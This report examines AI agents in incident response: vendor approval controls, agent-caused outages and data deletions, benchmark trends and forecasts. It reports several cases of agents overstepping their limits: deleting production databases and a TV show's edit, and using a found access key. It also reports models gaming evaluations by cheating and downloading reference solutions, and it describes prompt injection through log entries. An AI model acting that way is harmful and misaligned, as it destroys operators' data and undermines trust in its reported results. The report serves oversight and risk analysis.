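LaunchDarkly sells feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off without a new release. In its *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026), the engineer Ari Salem describes three agents that handle the company's own alerts. The first investigates each alert. If it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket. The second rechecks the evidence, then approves the plan, rewrites it or passes it to a person. The third changes the code and requests a review from the on-call engineer.

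A wrong repair therefore wastes some of a reviewer's time but causes no outage, as long as the reviewer notices it. The second agent is a useful filter, though it may miss the same errors as the first, as the model judges in SREGym did. Salem reports that alerts reach the review stage without routine human help, but this doesn't show how many of the repairs were right.

Anthropic uses Claude in a similar way for failures in continuous integration (CI), the automated system that builds and tests each code change. *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes an agent that searches several data sources in parallel and posts a report in the incident's chat channel. The agent reads a log of past incidents before each investigation and also updates the log. One entry is a correction of Malhotra, who had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file before checking the metrics. Most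 fixes arrive as code changes that the engineer on call reviews, merges and deploys.

Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. This is a measured result, but it covers only speed. Malhotra gives no accuracy rate and acknowledges that Claude's first answer is sometimes wrong. Anthropic also sells the product.

Malhotra has a second agent that releases new features gradually. It turns on a feature flag for a small share of traffic, watches for problems and raises or lowers the share by itself. The agent runs with Malhotra's permissions, which Google's rules for its agents would forbid. If there were a bad change, the access records might not show whether Malhotra or the agent made it.

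Palcuie, a colleague who keeps Claude's servers running, is more sceptical. In a 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie said that it can't, and pointed out that Anthropic was still hiring people for the job. Palcuie does rate Claude as superhuman at gathering evidence. While investigating a burst of server errors on New Year's Eve, Claude noticed that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same pattern, most of them dormant, and concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug.

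Claude was much worse at working out causes. Anthropic's servers cache earlier calculations. When they lose that cache, they have to repeat the work, so requests appear to double just as errors begin. Claude kept concluding that the company needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixed that mistake, but Palcuie expects Claude to confuse cause and coincidence in other situations that nobody has written down.

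### Changes that wait for approval

Until 25 August 2026, AWS DevOps Agent could investigate a customer's systems but not change them, apart from opening tickets and support cases. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) used two faults from an AWS demonstration to test the agent's new ability to change resources.

The customer first creates a role for the agent. AWS's ready-made version is broad and allows almost everything except managing identities and credentials. But the role is only a ceiling. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials for that operation alone, and only if it is on a list of supported operations. In set notation,

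$$\text{permitted} = \text{role} \cap \text{approved operation} \cap \text{supported list}.$$

The agent also refuses some operations even if the role allows them and the operator approves. It won't delete resources, loosen the limits on its own permissions, or start a program under a role that could indirectly give it wider access.

In Takayama's first test, a missing firewall rule had cut off a database. The agent planned to run the operation that adds such a rule, and the role allowed it, but AWS's list didn't include it, so the agent didn't add the rule. In the second test, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. The tests show that the controls work as AWS describes, but two demonstration faults are too few to show how often the agent proposes the right change.

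AWS also records the agent's reasoning and actions in a journal that the agent can't alter afterwards. AWS says customers remain responsible for setting the agent's permissions properly, controlling who can use it, and removing personal information from logs before the agent reads them. The clinic-booking company, for example, would have to check that patients' names don't appear in its error messages.

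### Acting alone

In July 2025, Microsoft required approval for every action that its Azure SRE Agent took on a customer's behalf. The agent now has two main settings. Microsoft's *Run modes* explains that in Review mode the agent proposes a change and waits for approval, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for test systems and trusted recurring tasks.

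The default settings don't match that advice. The agent starts in Review mode, but a new incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode, and the plan's setting takes precedence. A customer who writes a plan for production without changing the default may get an agent that acts without asking. Even in Autonomous mode, though, an agent that lacks the rights for a change has to ask an administrator to authorise it, and it can use the administrator's rights only for that operation.

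Microsoft's agent can also make many more kinds of changes than AWS's. Microsoft says it can run any operation available in Azure's command-line tool. Review mode covers only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send an email or post in a chat channel without approval unless the customer adds separate controls. In Microsoft's example of a successful autonomous repair, the agent restarts a slow application and reports that memory use is back to normal. Restarting a program with a memory leak would also lower its memory use for a while, without fixing the leak.

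Google's AI Operator responds first to production alerts. It runs several investigations at once, chooses a repair, and acts alone on minor incidents. After a repair, it waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert hasn't cleared. When it can't find the cause, it hands its notes to an engineer.

AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many it resolved. The faster recovery times they report come from two other tools, which help engineers investigate. One gives engineers a likely cause at the start of an incident, and in a controlled comparison it cut the time to restore service by 10%. The other builds a dashboard for each incident, and engineers can also start a repair from it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit this tool with cutting recovery time by about 44% on the incidents it supports, but they don't describe a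 comparison group, so some of that gain may come from the choice of incidents.

### One guarded change, step by step

Suppose the clinic-booking company used controls like those at Google and AWS on the morning its reminder program filled the database with open connections. The agent proposes stopping the program's four copies, restoring the previous version in the stored configuration, and starting one copy. The proposal has to name the program and the version; in Google's tests of AI Operator, an answer that only recommends a rollback counts as wrong.

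Ordinary software with fixed rules then checks the proposal. Google's version, Actus, confirms that the change relates to an open incident and that nobody else is making a conflicting change. It also does a dry run, which predicts the effects without making the change. If Actus finds the risk unusually high, it sends the request to a person, even if the agent could normally act alone.

The engineer on call sees the evidence and the dry run and approves the change. The agent receives credentials that work only for it. The agent stops the four copies, which frees their connections, and starts one copy of the old version. Starting only one also prevents the queued reminders from all going out at once.

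The agent then runs a 15-minute health check, because the leak took about six minutes to fill the database and a two-minute check would prove little. It checks whether the website's errors have stopped, the number of connections stays near its usual 40, and the queue is getting shorter. It then starts the other three copies. AI Operator's test, whether the alert has cleared, sounds weaker, though much depends on how well Google's engineers designed the alert.

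If the check fails, the usual response is to undo the change, but here that would bring back the leak. The plan therefore needs a different fallback, such as leaving the reminder program off. Patients would get their reminders late, but they could still book. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a related problem. When a company releases dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back to an old version may also remove a security fix. They prefer to switch off the faulty code with a feature flag.

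Google's engineers also have a "red button" that can pause every agent's changes at once or revoke agents' permission to act on their own across the whole company.

### Permission without published proof

Zhao and colleagues separate what a system can do, what it is permitted to do, and how good the evidence for it is. In Takayama's firewall test, ability exceeded permission. Zhao and colleagues point out that a simple controller can show the reverse, with permission to carry out one recovery action but no general ability to diagnose a fault.

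Of the 22 systems surveyed, only two could change running services, and both worked within tight limits. The evidence for one came from a user study, and the evidence for the other came from interactive test systems. Neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production, and deployment alone shows only that people use a system.

Zhao and colleagues also treat a test as evidence only for the component tested. By that rule, Google's 10% improvement is evidence for its advice tool but not for AI Operator. The best published evidence is therefore for a tool that cannot make changes, and none of comparable quality has been published for the agents that act alone. Google may well have better evidence internally, because it tests its agents every night on recent incidents and requires a statistically significant record of success before it lets them act alone.

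Microsoft's advice to customers is less demanding. The company suggests watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where people consistently approve its proposals. If one kind of incident occurs three times a week, four weeks produce 12 cases. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time would have a 28% chance of getting all 12 right ($0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$). To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a company would need about 300 cases without a mistake, which would take nearly two years. Few companies will wait that long, so most will have to rely on limiting the damage an error can do.

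### Outages and deleted data

The best-documented dispute concerns Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro make changes in December 2025 without oversight. Kiro reportedly deleted a customer-facing system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool.

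Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited, saying that it affected one service, which customers use to view their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also says it is entirely false that a second event affected AWS. The Decoder reports that Amazon had told the newspaper only that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service.

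The two accounts of the December event are largely compatible, because a badly configured role can allow a destructive change that an agent then chooses to make. Outsiders cannot tell whether an engineer with the same access would have chosen a smaller change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is a sensible response to either explanation. Ordinary automation can also do far more damage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a much larger AWS outage in October 2025 on a bug in its automation software.

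Other cases involve lost data and have less detailed public accounts. In the PocketOS case, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running a Claude model. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that it deleted the company's database in nine seconds. A red button to stop the agent would not have helped, because nobody could have pressed it in time. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent found an access key in the company's code and used it to reach the database. If so, limits on the agent's own account would not have helped either, because the key had its own permissions.

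In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for the test one and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups saved only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server and worked unsupervised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

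Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in a high number. The count also can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without harm over the same period, or how many failures companies did not disclose.

### How fast authority will widen

Vendors have quickly given agents more authority. Microsoft went from requiring approval for every action to letting customers turn off that requirement in little more than a year, and an AWS agent that could previously only investigate can now make changes. *AI Agents for Incident Response* (Budichenko, 2026), a presentation to reliability engineers, cites figures showing that 62% of organisations have started to adopt such agents and 49% are running pilots. These figures are little guide to how much authority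 organisations give agents, because a pilot may involve only a read-only assistant.

One reason to let agents act without approval is to reduce on-call work. Palcuie describes being on call as a tax on sleep and relationships that exists because systems can't look after themselves. An agent that investigates but needs approval removes only part of this burden, because someone still has to wake up at night to approve its actions. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that many users think constant human review defeats the purpose of automation.

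The amount of code is growing as well. Google's engineers expect AI to raise the number of code changes up to fourfold, and Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More releases mean more chances for something to break, while the number of people available to approve repairs grows slowly if at all. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that tired code reviewers start to approve changes without reading them properly. The same could happen with repairs, and the approval step would then delay them without adding much safety.

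In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), an executive at NeuBird, which sells an incident agent, describes a large technology company that used to take a week to install a security patch. The executive claims that NeuBird's agent can build and roll out a patch in seconds or less, under the customer's own approvals. A person would need longer than that to read the request, so either the figure leaves out the approval or the customer has automated it.

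AWS hopes to replace some human review with mathematical proof. Its Greenlight service, released in preview on 1 December 2026, translates a company's rules for an agent into formal logic and uses mathematical reasoning to verify that the agent can't break them. This could be very useful for a rule such as "never delete a backup", because ordinary testing can cover only some of the situations an agent might meet. But the service prevents only mistakes that the rules forbid, so an agent may still restart the wrong database without breaking any of them.

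The main argument for moving slowly is that an agent can make a mistake faster than a person and in more places at once. Google's engineers give this as a reason for their controls, and the vague-request tests by Ji and colleagues suggest that such mistakes would be common without those controls. Companies can reduce this risk by starting with changes that are easy to undo. Microsoft emphasises restricting the environment an agent works in, which would also help against a stray key like the one Smith describes.

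Security may be a harder problem, because an attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a log entry. This is known as prompt injection. AWS's security guidance, written before the August update, listed the agent's inability to change resources as its first safeguard against this. Now that the agent can make changes, protection depends largely on the operator's approval. The narrow credentials still prevent the agent from doing anything the operator didn't approve, but a planted log entry could lead it to propose a harmful change with a convincing explanation.

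Accountability is another reason for caution. Anthropic requires a named human owner for every code change, and Google gives each agent its own identity and keeps a permanent record of what it does. Such records show which agent acted, but a company still has to decide who is responsible for the result when nobody approved the action. Amazon blamed access settings in the Kiro case, and people who set an agent's permissions may grant fewer if they expect to be blamed for its mistakes.

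Practitioners disagree most about engineers' skills. Palcuie worries that if an agent answers the alerts, junior engineers will no longer learn from easy incidents and senior engineers will have less reason to fix underlying problems. Both groups would then be less prepared for the rare failure that an agent can't handle. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it is counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the volume of work, and want engineers to design the agents' limits and check their performance instead. That may suit Google, which has enough incidents to test its agents every night and enough engineers to specialise. At the clinic-booking company, the person who sets the agent's limits probably also has to repair the database when the agent can't, and may not have done so for a year.

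## What benchmark trends imply about the coming years

How soon companies stop approving every change depends partly on how quickly agents become more reliable. On software tasks, the length of the jobs that leading models can complete has doubled every few months. There is much less evidence on operations, and most of it comes from comparing an older model with a newer one on tests of a dozen or two tasks. Depending on which pair is compared, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would be either a few releases away or dozens.

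### How a time horizon works

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced its measure in *Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* (2025). METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires specialists with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions as the agents, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

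$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

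A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the system would often be quicker.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, then after $m$ months it has grown from $H_0$ to

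$$H=H_0\times 2^{m/D}.$$

Kwa and colleagues put $D$ at about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. Progress has since sped up. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, down from 109 days on the old set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

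### How solid the trend is

METR's earlier set of tasks had become too easy for the strongest models. The Decoder reports that only five of the set's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks separate the models. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting one mistake in the fit lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

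Cheating can greatly affect estimates of a model's time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers neither figure robust. The November update added longer tasks, which should help with the shortage of long tasks, but most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

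The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing how fast the horizons grow. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time too.

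In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether each doubling is equally hard. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this easier range.

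The projected time horizon by 2030 is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 25 working years by the end of 2029. If it doubles every seven months, the older estimate, it reaches about nine working months.

### From software to operations

Some of this progress will probably carry over to operations, because the work is mostly typed commands and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. Developers have also made the fastest progress on tasks where a program can check the answer, since they can train models on millions of checked attempts. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker where success takes judgment. Much of operations can be checked by a program,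 which can test, for example, whether a database is back within its limits. It is harder to check whether an agent understood a vague request.

A time horizon is based on task length, which roughly indicates difficulty but is a very poor guide to the main risk in operations, the damage a mistake can do. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a failed attempt does no damage. In the PocketOS case, the agent reportedly deleted the database in nine seconds. A person could have typed the same command just as quickly, so by METR's measure it was a very short task.

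An operations team also does many short jobs. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same logic a month of routine tickets is a series of 15-minute tasks. A team that wants to let an agent handle those tickets unsupervised needs to know the agent's 99% horizon much more than its 50% horizon.

A rough test suggests that time horizons measured on software tasks overpredict success in operations. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and GPT-5's value of $\beta$ should complete about 95% of one-hour tasks. On Incident-Arena, the live repair test, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its attempts. The same curve predicts that success rate for tasks that take a person about 26 hours. Nobody timed people on those repairs, but agents typically made their first correct change within four minutes, so 26 hours seems far too long. Part of the gap exists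 because Fu and colleagues chose tasks that target the models' weaknesses.

Data from inside AI companies point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well agents do the work that OpenAI employees give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks and 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but fail at 75% of tasks involving complex code for running models. Training-run checks are the closest of these to operations, and agents still fail about one in five of them.

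*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such company data to estimate time horizons, meaning how long a task can take a human before AI models fall below a given success rate. At 80% success, Faisal's summary gives horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap could come from the extrapolation, and employees may grade more strictly than METR's programs do. Still, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

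These figures give a rough range for when an agent might complete 99% of 15-minute tickets. GPT-5's implied 99% horizon of 30 seconds must double five times to reach 15 minutes, which would take until early 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or mid-2028 if each takes seven. OpenAI's internal horizon implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds in October 2026, which would reach 15 minutes in mid-2028 or early 2030 at the same two rates. Even this second pair of dates may be too early, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's trend. All four dates assume that one curve, fitted mostly to longer tasks, holds at 99%.

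### New models on the same test

A more direct approach is to compare an older and a newer model on the same operations test. On Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 passed 35.7% of attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%. The newer model did better on 13 of the 20 tasks, worse on three and the same on four. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol was smaller, from 37.3% to 39.3%, with GPT-6 Sol doing better on ten tasks and worse on six.

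Model names are a poor guide to which models to pair for comparison. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol and about a third as much per attempt, so OpenAI seems to have used its progress to make Sol cheaper. Its stronger new model, GPT-6 Astra, had a pass rate of 59.0%. Upgrading from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would have brought a bigger gain than upgrading from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, though Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol.

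InfraBench, the test of clusters and storage, shows the same unevenness. Claude Sonnet's mean score rose from 52.6% with version 4.6 to 77.2% with version 5, and its share of perfect attempts rose from 36.1% to 63.9%. Other pairs of versions that Gao and colleagues tested improved much less. The share of perfect attempts rose from 63.9% to 72.2% between Claude Opus 4.8 and 5, and from 63.9% to 66.7% between Gemini Flash 3.5 and 3.6.

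Progress on diagnosis has been moderate. The top score on ITBench-AA, which tests how well agents identify the causes of recorded incidents, rose from 47% in May 2026 to 56.2% in late November. SREGym's public leaderboard is hard to use for measuring progress because it covers 21 selected faults, while the published results cover 90 problems.

The published Incident-Arena and InfraBench results do not include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although they had the two highest scores on its general index of AI ability. Those tasks aren't operations work, but the result is a reason not to assume that the newest models have closed the gap.

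### Extrapolating from two points

Pass rates can't keep rising by 18 points per release, because they would soon exceed 100%. A common solution is to extrapolate the log-odds,

$$L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the pass rate. Equal steps in $L$ multiply the odds of success by the same factor each time. Going from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does going from 98% to 99%.

For Opus 5, $L$ is −0.59, and for Opus 5.5 it is 0.16, a step of 0.75. An agent reaches 90% when $L$ is 2.20 and 99% when it is 4.60. The number of further steps is therefore

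$$\frac{2.20-0.16}{0.75}\approx 2.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{4.60-0.16}{0.75}\approx 5.9.$$

If every release improved as much as this one, it would take about three more releases to reach 90% and about six to reach 99%. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs, using perfect attempts for InfraBench and rounding up to whole releases.

| Test | Models | Pass rate | Step in log-odds | Releases to 90% | Releases to 99% |
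|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-Arena | Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | 35.7% to 54.0% | 0.75 | 3 | 6 |
| Incident-Arena | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 37.3% to 59.0% | 0.88 | 3 | 5 |
| Incident-Arena | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 37.3% to 39.3% | 0.08 | 32 | 60 |
| InfraBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 1.14 | 2 | 4 |
| InfraBench | Kimi K2.7 Code to K3 | 55.6% to 66.7% | 0.47 | 4 | 9 |
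| InfraBench | Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | 63.9% to 72.2% | 0.38 | 4 | 10 |
| InfraBench | Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash | 63.9% to 66.7% | 0.12 | 13 | 32 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, six releases would take 15 months and 60 would take more than 12 years. Whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Sol is counted as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol alone can move the estimate from one end of that range to the other.

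The gain from each release is also uncertain, because each test has so few tasks. The differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on the 20 tasks give a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 32 points for the gain. Opus would need about 22 more releases to reach 99% at the low end of that range and about four at the high end. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, the interval runs from about −7 to 11 points, so the true gain could be zero or negative, in which case the extrapolation would never reach 99%.

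Two data points are also too few to check whether the steps are equal. One Incident-Arena task suggests that they may not be. In that task, the part of the chat system that puts messages in order has a fault, and only two of 150 attempts passed, both by GPT-6 Sol. An agent that never solves this task can't score above 95% overall, however reliable it becomes on the other 19. The last few percentage points may depend on a few unusual problems, and the average rate of progress is a poor guide to progress on those.

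The table makes stagnation look unlikely, since every pair improved at least slightly and three of the seven steps were large. It doesn't help much in predicting whether 99% will be reached in 2027 or in the 2030s.

### Twenty tasks without supervision

Even a high pass rate can leave a lot of failures. The next table assumes that an agent does 20 tasks a day for 250 days a year, and that each task succeeds or fails independently of the others.

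| Pass rate | Chance of a day without failures | Failures per day | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (GPT-6 Astra on Incident-Arena) | 0.003% | 8.2 | 2,050 |
| 77.8% (Claude Fable 5 on InfraBench) | 0.7% | 4.4 | 1,110 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 | 250 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 | 5 |

The tests in the first two rows are harder than a normal working day because they consist largely of difficult faults, but the general pattern still holds for easier work. A team would still have to fix the agent's mistakes every day even if its score rose from 77.8% to 95%, which would close most of the gap to 100%.

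Real failures aren't independent. METR found that on tasks close to its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent with a 77.8% pass rate either always succeeds or always fails at a given kind of task, and each day brings 20 tasks of a single kind. It would complete all 20 on 77.8% of days and fail all 20 on the rest. It would still average 4.4 failures a day, but if failures were independent, only one day in 150 would be perfect.

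GPT-6 Astra showed some of this on Incident-Arena, where it passed all 15 attempts on three of the 20 tasks and none on four.

Such predictability helps a company only if its tasks repeat or it can choose which ones to delegate. If each of the 20 tasks is drawn independently from the full mix, the agent's chance of getting all of them right is still 0.7%, even when its result on each kind of task is completely predictable. A clinic-booking company should therefore expect results near the benchmark average if it hands over whatever comes in, but could see far better ones if it hands over only password resets and disk clean-ups.

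### Retries and reviewers

In InfraBench, Fable 5 succeeded in 77.8% of its attempts and solved ten of the 12 tasks, or 83.3%, at least once in three attempts. If attempts were independent, each with a 77.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three would be 98.9%. Six of Fable 5's eight failed attempts were on the two tasks it never solved, so retries could have made up for only the other two failures. An agent with an 83.3% success rate would complete 20 independent tasks without a failure 2.6% of the time.

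Retrying also requires detecting each failure. On Incident-Arena, more than half of the failed attempts had restored the service, but unsafely, so a harness that retried only when the service was still down would miss them.

A human reviewer can catch some of the agent's mistakes. If the agent gets 77.8% of tasks right and the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, about 2.2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. The chance of getting through a day of 20 tasks without an unnoticed mistake is then 64%, which is higher than for an unreviewed agent that gets 97% of tasks right. For a company that wants safe results soon, adding a good reviewer improves reliability as much as several model releases would.

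The time needed for review, however, limits the savings. Suppose 20 tasks would take an engineer 15 minutes each, or five hours. Reviewing the agent's work at five minutes per task takes 100 minutes, and redoing the four failures that the reviewer catches takes another hour. The company saves a little under half of the engineer's time. If the agent's success rate rises from 80% to 99%, the saving rises only to about two thirds, because the engineer still reads every change.

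To save more, the company has to stop reviewing some kinds of task. Reviewers may also become less careful as the agent improves. Someone who finds one mistake a week instead of four a day may start to approve everything, so a catch rate of 90% could be hard to maintain.

### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best agents pass nearly all of it and it can no longer separate them. InfraBench could soon be saturated for the strongest configurations. An agent with a true success rate of 97% would complete all 36 of a configuration's attempts perfectly about a third of the time. A perfect score would therefore not show whether an agent was ready to work alone, since at 97% it would still fail about 150 tasks a year in the example above.

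High scores also become less trustworthy once tasks are public. In the latest InfraBench tests, one configuration twice downloaded the published reference solution. Gao and colleagues kept its results and disclosed the behaviour.

When agents can solve most of a benchmark, its builders usually add harder tasks. Gao and colleagues plan a larger set of tasks and want strong configurations to complete about half of them at the first attempt. If the new set is that hard, the best published score could fall from 77.8% to around 50% even though agents have improved. Anyone tracking progress to 2030 will need to run old and new models on the same version of a test.

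Confirming 99% reliability will take much larger tests than DBA-Bench, which has 106 tasks and is the largest of the live repair tests. That confirmation requires about 300 flawless cases, and each would have to be a different task, because repeating a familiar task shows little about performance on an unfamiliar one.

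## What forecasters expect and how accurate they have been

Benchmark trends allow such a wide range of dates that any forecast for 2030 relies heavily on forecasters' judgment. Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. They were more accurate about employment, as most expected AI to have little effect by now, and it has had little.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

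*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Some were Todd's own, from a March 2025 article. Others came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best forecasting records on geopolitical questions).

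| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
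| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

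The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons why the early forecasts were wrong. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but many of Todd's numbers fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%.

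Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's survey forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%), but too high on a test of fixing software bugs (88% against 80.9%). Their largest error was on the revenue of three AI companies, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion. The respondents were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

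The best-known aggressive forecast, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Published in 2025, it is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

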